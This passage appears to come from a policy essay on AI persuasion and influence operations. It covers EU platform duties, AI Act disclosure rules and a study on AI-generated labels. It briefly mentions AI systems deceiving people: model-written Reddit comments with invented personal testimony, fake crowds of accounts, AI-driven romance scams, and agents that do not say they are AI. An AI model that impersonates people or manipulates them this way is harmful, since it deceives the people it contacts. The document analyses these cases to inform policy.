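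The Digital Services Act, a separate European law, gives the largest platforms a reason to make the effort. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover if they fail to. Meta has to meet these duties for Facebook and Instagram, even though it can decline to sign a code about its models.

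Platforms and developers would also catch more influence operations by sharing information. Neither sees a whole operation, because the developer has the instructions given to the model and the platform has the accounts. A platform's list of suspicious accounts could help a developer find the people behind them, as long as those people use a hosted model for at least part of the work.

### Does it help to tell people?

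Disclosure is an attractive remedy because it doesn't require anyone to decide how much persuasion is too much. People learn that they are dealing with a machine and make up their own minds. The transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act take this approach, and they began to apply on 2 August 2026:

- Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
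- Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. A 2026 amendment gave systems already on the market a few more months to comply.
- Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The same applies to AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

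Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested whether such a disclosure makes people harder to persuade (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, *PNAS Nexus*). About 1,600 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third nothing.

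More than 90% of the people who saw a label believed it. The messages shifted attitudes by almost ten points on average. The labels did not significantly change that shift, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

The result fits the other evidence on why AI persuades. If people are persuaded mainly by facts and arguments, it shouldn't matter much whether a person or an AI put them together. For example, readers who learn that an AI wrote the case for paying student athletes can still find its reasons convincing.

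With three groups of roughly 530 people, the study could have missed a reduction of up to about two points, assuming the same spread of answers as in the sample-size examples for persuasion trials. The label also described the AI as an expert, which may have reassured people. A plain notice that "this was written by AI", or a warning that the writer had instructions to persuade them, might have a larger effect.

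More importantly, the participants read a single message that made an argument, whereas many of the deceptions in 2025 and 2026 depended on a false identity. If Reddit users had known that a model wrote the Zurich team's comments, they would have known that the personal testimony in them was invented. A label would also expose a fake crowd, since forty accounts that agree are only impressive if readers believe they belong to forty people. Someone who learns in the first message that a new friend on WhatsApp is a program may never form the attachment that a romance scam needs. Nobody has properly tested this, but these cases suggest that disclosure protects people much better against impersonation than against argument.

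People who impersonate others are the least likely to comply with labelling rules. A fraudster already breaking the law won't add a notice to his emails, and an operator with a downloaded model can remove the code that adds the marks. The editorial exemption leaves another gap. An article may need no label if a real outlet reviews it and takes responsibility for it, even if an invented journalist submitted it and a model wrote much of it.

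The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI should have more effect on companies that follow the law. Most widely used agents didn't disclose by default that they were AI, and a supplier that sells in Europe now has good reason to change this. An agent that discloses it can still be wrong or persuasive, but the person it contacts knows to check whether a human is responsible for the message.
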